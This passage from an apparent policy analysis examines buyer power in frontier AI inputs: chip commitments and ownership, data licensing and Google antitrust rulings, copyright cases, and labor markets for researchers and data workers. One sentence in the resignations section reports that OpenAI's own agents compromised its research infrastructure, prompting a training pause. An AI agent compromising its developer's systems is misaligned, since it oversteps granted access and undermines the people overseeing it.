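Nvidia is itself one of the largest buyers in the supply chain. It depends on memory makers for the fast memory in its accelerators and on TSMC for manufacturing and packaging, and a few sellers dominate both markets. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer.

Nvidia expected a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, so it would spend about $28.50 on its products for every $100 of sales. At that rate, $390 billion of supplies would support nearly $1.4 trillion of sales, or more than two and a half years of sales at the $130 billion it forecast for that quarter. Some of the commitments may cover other things, so this is a rough estimate.

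Orders this large could leave less memory and packaging for companies that make competing chips. But Nvidia expects to grow by 75 percent in fiscal 2028, so it's impossible to tell from the totals alone whether it ordered more than it needed.

Nvidia's size has not given it control over what it pays. Its forecast margin implies that its costs per dollar of sales would rise by about 13 percent in one quarter. Blackwood mentions memory costs as a concern, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. If the margin recovers, Nvidia will probably have passed the increase on to its customers, which would be further evidence that they can't dictate prices. If the margin stays down while costs remain high, the large buyers may have more bargaining power than they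 now appear to have.

The commitments also weaken Nvidia's position in a slump, because it would have to keep paying for supplies or renegotiate while its customers could wait to buy.

### Owners and users

The largest owners of chips are often not the companies that train frontier models with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). The table compares these estimates with the ownership estimates.

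| Company | Owned (millions of H100-equivalents) | Used by its frontier developer (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google | 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | No estimate | |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate | |
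| Oracle | 1.0 | No estimate | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | No estimate | |

A law that applied to every company owning at least 500,000 H100-equivalents would cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, but not OpenAI, the largest user in the table, or Anthropic. If the same threshold applied to the chips frontier developers use, the law would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, but not Oracle or CoreWeave, which mainly rent chips out. A regulator needs the law to cover users if it wants to question everyone who could train a frontier model, and owners if it wants records from someone other than the developer.

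The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's total. Much of the rest runs advertising systems and other products or serves ordinary cloud customers. A company's chip purchases are therefore a poor guide to its work on frontier AI. Google DeepMind used about a third of the computing power Google owned, and Meta's AI lab used a little under half of what Meta owned.

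The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind, where the upper end is 2.5 times the lower, and Meta, where it is 2.7 times. For OpenAI it is about 1.75 times. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, whereas Epoch AI has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and everything else. Renting chips at least creates an invoice, so a duty to report how a company uses its own chips would add the most information where the owner and the developer are the same company.

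The regulator could in principle work out OpenAI's use of computing power from the records of its main suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from those of Google and Amazon, but use is harder to trace when companies rent from each other. Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, and Meta has signed deals with Google and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If a neocloud correctly reported Microsoft as its customer, the regulator still wouldn't know who trained a model on the chips. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers would therefore have to apply to every company in the rental chain.

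Even ownership can be unclear. The companies Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the Abilene data center site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. xAI owns one of its two main data centers jointly with outside investors. A law that put duties on "the owner" would have to specify whether this was the owner of the building or of the chips, and lawyers would probably find arrangements that didn't clearly fit either definition.

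Any fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. If lawmakers had set a threshold of 100,000 in 2023 to capture only the leading developers, by September 2025 it would also have covered Tesla, which works mainly on self-driving cars and had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training.

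The division between owners and users is changing too. Anthropic will own a large number of chips once its TPUs arrive, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A duty that covered both large owners and large users would still work after such changes, though it would produce some duplicate reports.

A regulator would need to know how many chip-hours each final user consumes, with training and research separated from inference, to find out how much of frontier development each kind of duty would cover. The split matters because OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. Cloud companies' billing records could supply the chip-hours for rented chips. Google and Meta would have to report their internal use.

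## Data: how much of it is bought at all

Purchase records are less useful for data than for chips, because a developer can collect much of its training data without paying anyone. A rule on large data buyers would apply only to the data they buy, and outsiders don't know what share of all training data that is.

### Four sources of data

Licensed data is bought under a contract that states the price, and the seller has a copy. Scraped data comes from public web pages, which a developer's software copies without asking. A company that runs a social network or a video site can also train on what its users post, under terms of service that the users accept with a click. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have been changing such terms, although the US Federal Trade Commission warned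 companies that this may be deceptive. Synthetic data is produced by an AI model.

| Source | What the developer pays | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed data | A fee to the owner | The seller |
| Scraped data | The cost of running the software | The website, if it keeps visitor logs |
| Posts by the company's own users | Nothing beyond the cost of the service | Usually nobody |
| Synthetic data from its own model | Computing power | The cloud company, but only as computing time |

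The same material can fall into different rows for different companies. Google pays $60 million a year for Reddit users' posts, but needs no contract for videos on YouTube, which it owns. A reporting duty meant for the largest firms would therefore work poorly if it applied only to data purchases, because it would miss the most data at companies with large platforms and leave more of the reporting to developers without one.

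### Seventy-three public deals

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in 6 and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, in 3. The buyer's name isn't public in 8 others. News was the most common type, with 26 deals, followed by images with 16, academic material with 15 and user-generated content with 14.

These counts don't show whether the market is highly concentrated. Perplexity ranks third among the named buyers, so the named buyers below it made at most three deals each. The HHI by number of deals could be as low as about 1,240 if the eight unnamed buyers were all different companies, or as high as about 2,180 if all eight were OpenAI. The US agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market is 1,800.

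An index based on money could be very different again, but 57 of the 73 deals have no public price. The other 16 total $677.3 million, using the low end wherever sources gave a range. News Corp's contract with OpenAI, at roughly $250 million over five years, equals more than a third of that sum. If the 57 unpriced deals were as large on average as the 16 priced ones, all 73 would total about $3.1 billion over several years, less than 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2026.

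Only six of the deals share revenue with the people who made the material, and the only one whose payout is public paid $2,500. Reddit had made $203 million from data licenses by early 2024 and passed none of it on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Revenue sharing matters for oversight as well as fairness, because a developer that owes royalties has to count how often it uses each source, and an auditor could check that count. Flat fees, which OpenAI pays under most of the news contracts whose terms are known, give a developer no such reason to keep records.

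The list leaves out every deal that both sides kept quiet. It also can't show what share of a model's training data was licensed, since a company could sign 24 licenses and still scrape nearly everything else. Some news licenses may matter more for displaying articles in answers than for training.

Google has since started a much larger program, a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for their contributions to its AI products, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). If each publisher counted as one deal, Google would have 106 of 173 deals and OpenAI 24. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the payments depend on whether a publisher's content contributes significantly to an answer. To make these payments, Google has to track that use, but not what it trains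 on.

### Publishers' dependence on Google

Google can get most publishers' articles without a license because publishers need its search engine. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, by Singh and Scott Morton, argues that this amounts to monopsony power and that Google has used it illegally. Scott Morton is a former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division.

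The argument starts from a 2024 court ruling that Google had illegally monopolized general search, with a share above 80 percent since at least 2009. A search engine needs publishers' pages, so the dominant seller of search is also the dominant buyer of pages to index. Google also uses these pages to train its models and for grounding, which means giving a model relevant pages to draw on while it writes an answer. Since 2024 it has placed such answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results. A publisher that refuses to let Google use its pages for AI in these ways also loses visibility in search.

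Suppose a publisher makes $1 million a year, $600,000 of it from visitors sent by Google, and AI Overviews cost it $60,000 in lost visits. Leaving Google would cost ten times as much as staying, so the publisher stays and receives no payment for the AI use. The first section's markdown can't be calculated here because the price it divides by is zero. The publisher gets visitors in return, but Google decides how many to send.

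Estimates of how many visits websites lose to AI summaries vary widely. Singh and Scott Morton cite the Pew Research Center, which found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of search-page visits with an AI summary and about 15 percent of those without one. Part of this gap may exist because summaries appear for questions that need no further reading. They also cite a more skeptical analysis, in which a summary reduces clicks by 35 percent but appears in only about 30 percent of searches, which implies a loss of about 10 percent of all clicks. Even that may be too high, since in 80 percent of cases Google had previously shown a short extract that also reduced clicks. Other estimates of how often summaries appear range from 13 to 55 percent of searches, which would put the loss between about 5 and 19 percent.

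Singh and Scott Morton want Google to need each publisher's permission for each kind of use, so that publishers can refuse AI use and stay in search. This may not raise the price of their content much on its own. If one publisher refuses, Google can write the overview from a competitor's article, and the first publisher loses the visits anyway, so each publisher would accept very little for permission. Singh and Scott Morton also consider limited collective bargaining and rates set by a court or regulator, because they think stopping the illegal conduct won't be enough to restore competition.

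A company with enough power over its suppliers doesn't have to sign contracts with them. The argument therefore implies that a regulator using purchase records would probably find few data contracts to inspect at the company that depends least on publishers' consent.

### Rulings on AI Overviews

Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in 2025 on a similar theory. Penske's claims included coercive reciprocal dealing, monopoly maintenance and tying, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* (2026). Coercive reciprocal dealing means using power in one trade to make a partner accept another. Google replied that it isn't obliged to index anyone's content on their preferred terms.

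Judge Amit Mehta, who also wrote the 2024 ruling against Google, dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. The publishers had described a bargain in which they provide content and Google sends them visitors. Mehta found that they had shown only an "expectation" of visitors, which he wrote "is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

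At a hearing in August, Mehta had said the publishers' situation "seems really unfair" (Montti, 2026, *Judge In Penske Vs Google Says AI Situation "Seems Really Unfair"*). The order expresses some sympathy too, but Mehta thought the problem might be one for Congress or regulators rather than antitrust law, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026). Chegg and Penske can appeal.

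In March, Mehta dismissed a suit against Google by two owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that he found they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google has monopoly power in online news.

These rulings are a serious obstacle to using US antitrust law for this purpose, but they are weak evidence about Google's power as a buyer. Mehta dismissed the September suits based on the complaints, before any trial of the economic evidence. Whether there was an agreement also matters to some antitrust claims, while economists would ask how many publishers would leave if Google offered them worse terms.

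The government's case against Google hasn't helped publishers so far. Judge Mehta declined to make Google give them more choice over how it uses their content, because he saw no connection between that remedy and Google's violations. Both sides appealed and asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the court overturned the finding that Google monopolized search, Singh and Scott Morton's argument would lose its premise.

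European law may suit the publishers better. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google broke EU competition rules by using publishers' content for AI Overviews without consent, payment or a way to opt out. Singh and Scott Morton explain that EU law can treat an unfair price or condition as an abuse in itself, so the missing agreement might not matter there. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority proposed in January 2026 that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving search. Publishers could then at least offer to sell the use of their content in AI Overviews separately.

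### When copyright law makes a developer buy

A developer that can legally train on a web page for free has little reason to pay for it. In the United States, whether such training is legal depends largely on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

The first appeals court to consider fair use for AI training rejected the defense on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. The startup Ross Intelligence used material derived from the headnotes to build an AI legal search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court emphasized that Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes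 for a highly similar purpose.

Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the ruling as ending fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That is much broader than the holding as Judge Montgomery-Reeves summarized it, and the opinion calls the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". Ross's tool was also closer in purpose to Westlaw than a general chatbot usually is to the books and articles it learned from.

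Interest groups disagree about how far the ruling will extend. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

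If courts did adopt the broad reading, licensing by large buyers could create obligations for small ones, even if the large buyers didn't intend it. Each license that OpenAI signs is evidence that a market exists, and the more developed the market, the harder it would be for a startup to defend unlicensed training. The broad reading would also bring more data into the part of the market that a regulator can see. This is one of the few cases where entrenchment and visibility clearly increase together.

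A legal threat can also lead developers to buy data before any court has ruled. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance of owing $1.5 billion would save money on average by paying less than $150 million for a license that removed the risk. Jia and colleagues connect four of the 73 deals they studied with litigation, and they suspect the parties signed with a court case in mind.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement with authors, which a court approved in July 2026, according to Mills. Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, but that overstates what the authors had won. The trial judge had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies.

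Under that ruling, a developer needs a lawful copy of each book, but not a license. A million books at an assumed $20 each would cost $20 million, and buying them would not limit how the developer uses them or require it to report anything. Copyright law can therefore lead developers to make purchases that a regulator could see but couldn't easily attach conditions to.

Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, and Mills reports that the suit includes claims that the company got around technical protections. If such claims succeed, a publisher could make developers pay for access by blocking their software, even where training itself is lawful. The outcome matters most for new articles, because developers already have copies of much of the older web.

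### Licenses that small developers can't afford

News Corp's contract averages about $50 million a year, which would be about 1.4 percent of OpenAI's 2024 revenue of more than $3.5 billion. The same fee would take the whole budget of a developer that spends $50 million a year. If building a good model required several such licenses, small firms couldn't enter the market without very large amounts of outside funding.

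This argument's weak point is its assumption that every developer would pay the same price. An owner can copy its archive at no extra cost, so it gains from selling to a small firm at almost any price, as long as the large customers still pay theirs. A small firm may also not need the archive, because it can adapt an existing model with data for one profession or train on material that is free to use.

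Exclusivity is a more serious problem. Suppose an archive's owner could charge a large developer $50 million and twenty small ones $500,000 each, for a total of $60 million. The large developer could get an exclusive license by offering slightly more than that total, and would do so if keeping the archive from its rivals were worth more than the extra $10 million. Since most contracts are private, outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. A competition authority could ask for the contracts and look for exclusive terms, which would be more useful than counting deals.

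Negotiating a contract also costs money. If lawyers on both sides cost $200,000 per contract, a sale worth $500,000 still goes ahead but one worth $100,000 doesn't. Standardized access is meant to solve this problem, and Jia and colleagues propose one version, a marketplace called the Equitable Data-Value Exchange.

One proposed marketplace would begin by matching data to tasks. A buyer would train small models on samples from many sources, use the results to predict how much each source would improve the full model, and then buy the best combination. Sellers whose data worked well together could form a temporary group for that sale, with the price based on the predicted improvement. Records of where each item came from would show how to divide the money.

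This could help small buyers, who wouldn't need a team to find and negotiate with hundreds of owners, and small sellers, whose work developers now mostly scrape or ignore. But it depends on methods that don't fully exist. Jia and colleagues list several open problems, including whether predictions from small tests hold for other kinds of data and more complex tasks, and whether anyone can run such tests across millions of data sets at a reasonable cost. A seller also has to describe its data well enough to attract buyers without giving away the valuable part.

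A court or regulator could standardize access more simply by setting a rate, one of the remedies that Singh and Scott Morton discuss for Google. With a public rate and a duty to sell to everyone, exclusive contracts would disappear and the cost of bargaining would fall. But a flat rate would add a fixed cost for small firms, and a rate set too low would leave publishers little better off.

Open access also has a safety drawback. A medical archive that must sell to every developer at a set price can't turn away a careless one, just as a cloud company that must accept all customers can't refuse a developer that fails an audit. An exception for hazardous material would be easier to write for data than for computing power, because most archives contain nothing dangerous and the law could list the few that do.

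### What a license could record

A license can record where data came from, when the developer received it and how the developer may use it. It could distinguish training from displaying extracts, ban resale and require the developer to keep a log of the models it trains on the data. A regulator that saw the same license form from every large buyer could compare the buyers' records and, if one looked incomplete, ask the sellers for their copies.

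A survey of more than 1,800 data sets, cited by Jia and colleagues, found that more than 70 percent lacked license information and that over half of the licenses listed contained errors. Companies that gather material from many people often drop the details of who made it. Jia and colleagues also point out that even a correct license doesn't show how people use the data afterwards.

One proposal is software that attaches a history to each data set and model and updates it automatically during training. The history would have to include how the developer filtered the data, because two developers can buy the same archive and train on different halves of it. Developers may not want to reveal such choices to competitors, but they could report them confidentially to a regulator. The records could still become very large when millions of people contributed to the data.

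Better records would help with disputes over payment, consent and privacy. It is much less certain that they would help limit dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Of the 73 public deals, 56 cover news, images and user-generated content, and few of these archives are likely to contain much technical detail about weapons. The 15 academic deals are more relevant, since a publisher of chemistry or biology journals could exclude certain papers or require the buyer to test the trained model for hazardous knowledge.

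Even then, the developer might find the same facts in free papers, textbooks or patents. A publisher that discovers a problem after training can end the license, but the model keeps what it learned unless the developer retrains or withdraws it.

Data controls could matter more for small specialized models such as the protein model AlphaFold 2, which oversight based on computing power can miss. But a rule on data purchases wouldn't reliably catch such models either, since AlphaFold 2 learned largely from a public archive of protein structures. For data that is both scarce and hazardous, it would be more effective to require whoever holds it to check who asks for a copy, whether or not they pay.

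## Labor: researchers and data workers

The standard theory of buyer power fits labor better than data because a worker's time, unlike a data set, can't be copied. Frontier developers bid hard for the best researchers but pay many data workers by the task, so an employer could have little power over researchers and a great deal over data workers.

### Where AI staff go

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced job moves between 2010 and 2022 using a database of about 535 million employment records. They counted a move as AI hiring if the title or description of the job the worker left contained one of 213 AI-related terms. They included only moves between listed companies headquartered in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

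They also defined each market's core of well-connected firms as the top tenth by a score that is high for firms hiring from other high-scoring firms.

| Measure | AI hiring | Other hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hires going to the top tenth of hiring firms, 2010 | 55.8% | About 83% |
| The same share, 2022 | 73.0% | About 83% |
| US core firms still in the core a year later | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| European core firms still in the core a year later | 66.9% | 91.0% |
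| Southeast Asian core firms still in the core a year later | 32.0% | 79.8% |

AI hiring became much more concentrated over those twelve years, but in 2022 it was still less concentrated than other hiring. The top tenth is also a large group, about 225 of the 2,255 firms in the US network for AI staff in 2022. If those firms shared 73 percent of hires equally, they would add only about 24 points to the HHI. The true shares are certainly less equal, but the top tenth's share can't be used to tell whether five companies or fifty do most of the hiring.

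Li and colleagues estimate that a US firm that had already hired ten times as many AI workers as another would attract about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about 9 times in other hiring. Even so, the leading firms changed often. If each US core firm had the same 72.6 percent chance of staying in the core every year, only 38 percent would remain after three years, against 74 percent in other hiring. This calculation overstates turnover somewhat if the same firms repeatedly move above and below the cutoff, but a rule naming the leading employers of AI staff would probably go out of date even faster than a list of chip buyers.

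These figures describe AI jobs in general. The ten best-connected US firms included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, none of which trains frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was a listed company. The data also end in 2022, because coverage of later moves is worse, so they include almost none of the hiring that followed ChatGPT's release on 30 November that year. A government could fill the gap with tax records, which already show each worker's employer and pay, if the large developers also reported which of their staff work on frontier models.

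### How a secret pact lowered pay

In Caldwell and colleagues' analysis, workers who leave after a pay cut either move to one of the other employers they know about or stop working altogether. A worker who is considering more employers is therefore more likely to leave.

Suppose that after a 1 percent pay cut, 0.8 percent of a lab's researchers would leave for each of three rival labs and 0.2 percent would quit the field. The lab's labor supply elasticity would be 2.6, and under the markdown rule it would pay researchers 72 percent of what they add to its revenue. If two of the rivals stopped hiring from the lab, the elasticity would fall to 1 and pay would fall to 50 percent of what researchers add.

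From at least 2005 through 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar secretly agreed not to recruit each other's workers. A US Justice Department investigation ended the arrangement. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, used salary reports from Glassdoor to compare pay at these companies with pay at similar companies outside the pact, before and after it ended. The agreements lowered salaries by 5.6 percent on average, and also reduced stock bonuses and job satisfaction. Gibson's earlier estimate of the salary loss, in *Policy Brief* (2021), was similar, at about 5 percent.

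The 5.6 percent drop is smaller than the one in the invented example, perhaps because workers had many employers outside the pact and could still apply to those inside it. An employer that faces an elasticity of 4 pays 80 percent of a worker's value. Cutting that pay by 5.6 percent brings it to 75.5 percent of the worker's value, which is what an employer would pay at an elasticity of about 3.1.

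When tech companies agreed not to poach each other's workers, each affected worker lost around $28,000 over five years, and together they lost at least $3.1 billion, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. The companies paid $435 million in damages, or 14 cents for each dollar of lost pay, which would hardly deter even a company that expected to be caught. There are fewer frontier developers than there were companies in the pact, so they could reach a similar understanding more easily. If lawmakers ever let them coordinate on safety, the permission should explicitly exclude hiring and pay.

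### Bidding for researchers

Recent offers suggest that frontier developers are competing for at least their most wanted staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Large companies have also paid for whole teams without buying their employers. Microsoft reportedly paid the startup Inflection about $650 million in 2024, mainly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. Google agreed to a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf in 2025, worth about $2.4 billion.

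Employers can have buyer power even when pay is high. If a researcher's idea saves 2 percent of a developer's $10 billion computing budget, it is worth $200 million to the developer, which would keep half of that value even after paying the researcher $100 million. The most famous offers went to very few people, and an engineer who keeps the training software running may have much less bargaining power.

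Hiring a whole team can reduce competition for everyone else, because it removes an independent employer from the market. Merger law sometimes covers this. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but then cleared the deal.

Caldwell and colleagues place most estimates of the labor supply elasticity facing an employer between 1 and 4, with a median of around 2, across many industries and countries. A higher figure is plausible for star researchers, given how labs bid for them. A better test would be whether many researchers leave a lab within a few months of its pay falling behind other labs'. If they do, the lab never had much power over them.

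### An elasticity of 0.1

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people and companies, called requesters, post small paid tasks such as labeling pictures. Workers can switch requesters in seconds, so one might expect a requester that pays badly to attract no workers.

However, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk respond little to pay. They first analyzed a large data set of tasks copied from the site, using double machine learning. This method predicts both the pay and the workers' response from each task's features, then tests whether the unpredicted part of the pay explains the unpredicted part of the response. This keeps differences between tasks, such as difficulty, from distorting the estimate. They also reanalyzed five experiments that had set pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around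 0.1, so a requester that cut its pay by 10 percent would lose only about 1 percent of the work.

A profit-maximizing requester that followed the markdown rule would pay 0.1/1.1, or 9 percent, of what the task is worth to it.

| Elasticity facing the employer | Pay as a share of the work's value | Markdown as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Mechanical Turk) | 9% | 1,000% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
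| 2 (median estimate across industries) | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 10% |

A task worth $1.10 would then pay 10 cents. Requesters may keep less than the 91 percent of the value that this implies. Caldwell and colleagues give several reasons why an employer might pay more than the rule predicts, including that it thinks low pay is unfair or expects better pay to make people work harder. A requester who posts a few hundred tasks a year has probably never measured the elasticity. The rule also depends on the elasticity at the pay the requester finally chooses, and many workers who accept a cut from 50 cents to 45 might leave long before pay fell to 10 cents.

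The argument about effort looks weak on this site. In *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, Kingsley, Gray and Suri describe a puzzling finding in crowdsourcing research that higher pay doesn't bring better work. If that is right, a requester gains little in quality by paying more.

Caldwell and colleagues note that experiments with wages tend to give lower elasticities than studies of how employment and wages respond to changes in demand for a firm's products. Even so, the estimate of 0.1 is a twentieth of the median, and it came from a market with many buyers, so counting buyers would have been a very poor way to detect this power.

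If further tasks were worth the same $1.10, any legal pay floor between 10 cents and $1.10 would raise workers' pay without giving the requester a reason to post less work. US minimum wage law doesn't generally protect independent contractors, so lawmakers would have to extend it or write a separate rule.

### When a data company loses a customer

Developers now get much of the data work for frontier models through specialized companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the workers. The tasks have become harder. Mercor, which supplies doctors, lawyers and other professionals, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. These professionals can turn down a bad offer, so an estimate from Mechanical Turk is a poor guide to their pay.

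Data companies depend on a few large customers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend around $200 million with the company that year but now intended to leave. The planned spending was equal to 23 percent of Scale's 2024 revenue of about $870 million. OpenAI also cut back its work with Scale. In July Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14 percent of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors.

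Scale's rivals were ready to take the work. Surge AI had reportedly earned more than $1 billion in 2024, more than Scale, and Mercor was growing quickly. A large developer can thus change contractors with little delay, while a contractor that loses one developer may have to shrink. If the law required every large developer to demand an audit of its contractors, few contractors in that position could refuse.

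Scale's other customers worried that Meta could learn about their research from the work they ordered. A regulator could learn a good deal from the same orders. If a developer hires 200 virologists to write and grade problems, it is probably trying to make its model better at virology, and it places the order before the model is finished. A regulator couldn't learn anything so specific from records of chip purchases. Developers could report contracts for expert work in a short list of dangerous fields, such as virology and computer intrusion, which would add little work for a small firm with no such contracts.

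A developer could avoid reporting by using its own employees, so the rule would have to cover work in those fields whoever does it. When one model writes problems and another grades them, there would be no contract or payroll record, so the reporting requirement would cover less of the work as developers replace human graders with AI.

### Duties on employers and rights for staff

Licensing every AI researcher would be difficult because nobody agrees on who counts as one. Li and colleagues needed 213 terms to find AI jobs, and still had to count jobs without a usable title or description as non-AI jobs. Licensing would also make researchers scarcer and help those already licensed ask for higher pay.

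A narrower rule could require a named license holder to sign a safety assessment before a developer starts a training run above a set size, much as a licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge. That person could lose the license for signing a false assessment, and so would have a professional reason to refuse. But the developer would choose whom to hire, and could look for someone lenient. Assuming the post cost $500,000 a year, it would take 1 percent of a small developer's $50 million budget, a noticeable but affordable expense.

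Whistleblower protection matters more where employers are few. If a researcher reports one frontier developer, the other four or five may refuse to hire them too. If that researcher earns $1 million a year and could earn $300,000 outside frontier AI, being shut out for five years would cost them $3.5 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Under the same rule, a $10 million fine would earn the researcher between $1 million and $3 million, which is less than they would lose. Rewards would have to be larger, or the law would have to make retaliation by other employers easier to prove.

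California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has a weaker claim to protection. Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. It dropped the practice after press reports.

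Noncompete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival for some time after they leave, make it harder to quit and so give employers more power. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, does not enforce them. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

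A ban would help new companies hire experienced people, which would make entrenchment less likely. It would also help spread knowledge of how to build powerful models. Li and colleagues found that firms whose position in the hiring network improved sharply were later worth about 10 percent more than similar firms. They suggest that new staff may bring useful know-how, although better prospects could also attract both staff and investors. Someone who thinks safety depends on having few frontier developers would see this mobility as a drawback.

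Visa rules make it hard for some researchers to leave their employers. A worker in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or change immigration status. Resigning in protest is therefore much riskier for that worker than for a citizen. The government could give more time to anyone who has reported a safety problem to a regulator, which would affect only employers whose staff had something to report.

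A government could also allow only developers that meet safety standards to sponsor new visas. That would pressure companies because they badly want to hire from abroad, but the burden would fall partly on immigrant staff who had done nothing wrong. A company could respond by opening an office in London or Toronto instead.

### Resignations as a check

Researchers might restrain their employers without a regulator by refusing dangerous work or leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken." On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal for safety-minded staff to leave the frontier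 developers.

The resignations drew much public attention, but there is little sign that they slowed the work. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Its clearest recent slowdown came before the resignations and was a response to its discovery in July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes this slowdown as a two-week pause in one kind of training on the company's latest models.

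Staff have had more effect when they acted together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft, another very large employer, had offered them all jobs. But the employees also reversed a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee the company. Staff can therefore use their leverage to shield a company's leaders from oversight, as well as to protect the public from the company.

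Bengio's advice has a drawback that depends on how many people follow it. If 20 cautious researchers leave a lab of 100, the lab probably loses most of the people who would have reported a problem or argued for a delay. If they join another frontier developer, the industry may not slow down at all. Some people can do more by staying and speaking out. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, while still OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A junior researcher would take a greater risk by doing the same.

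### Agents that do research

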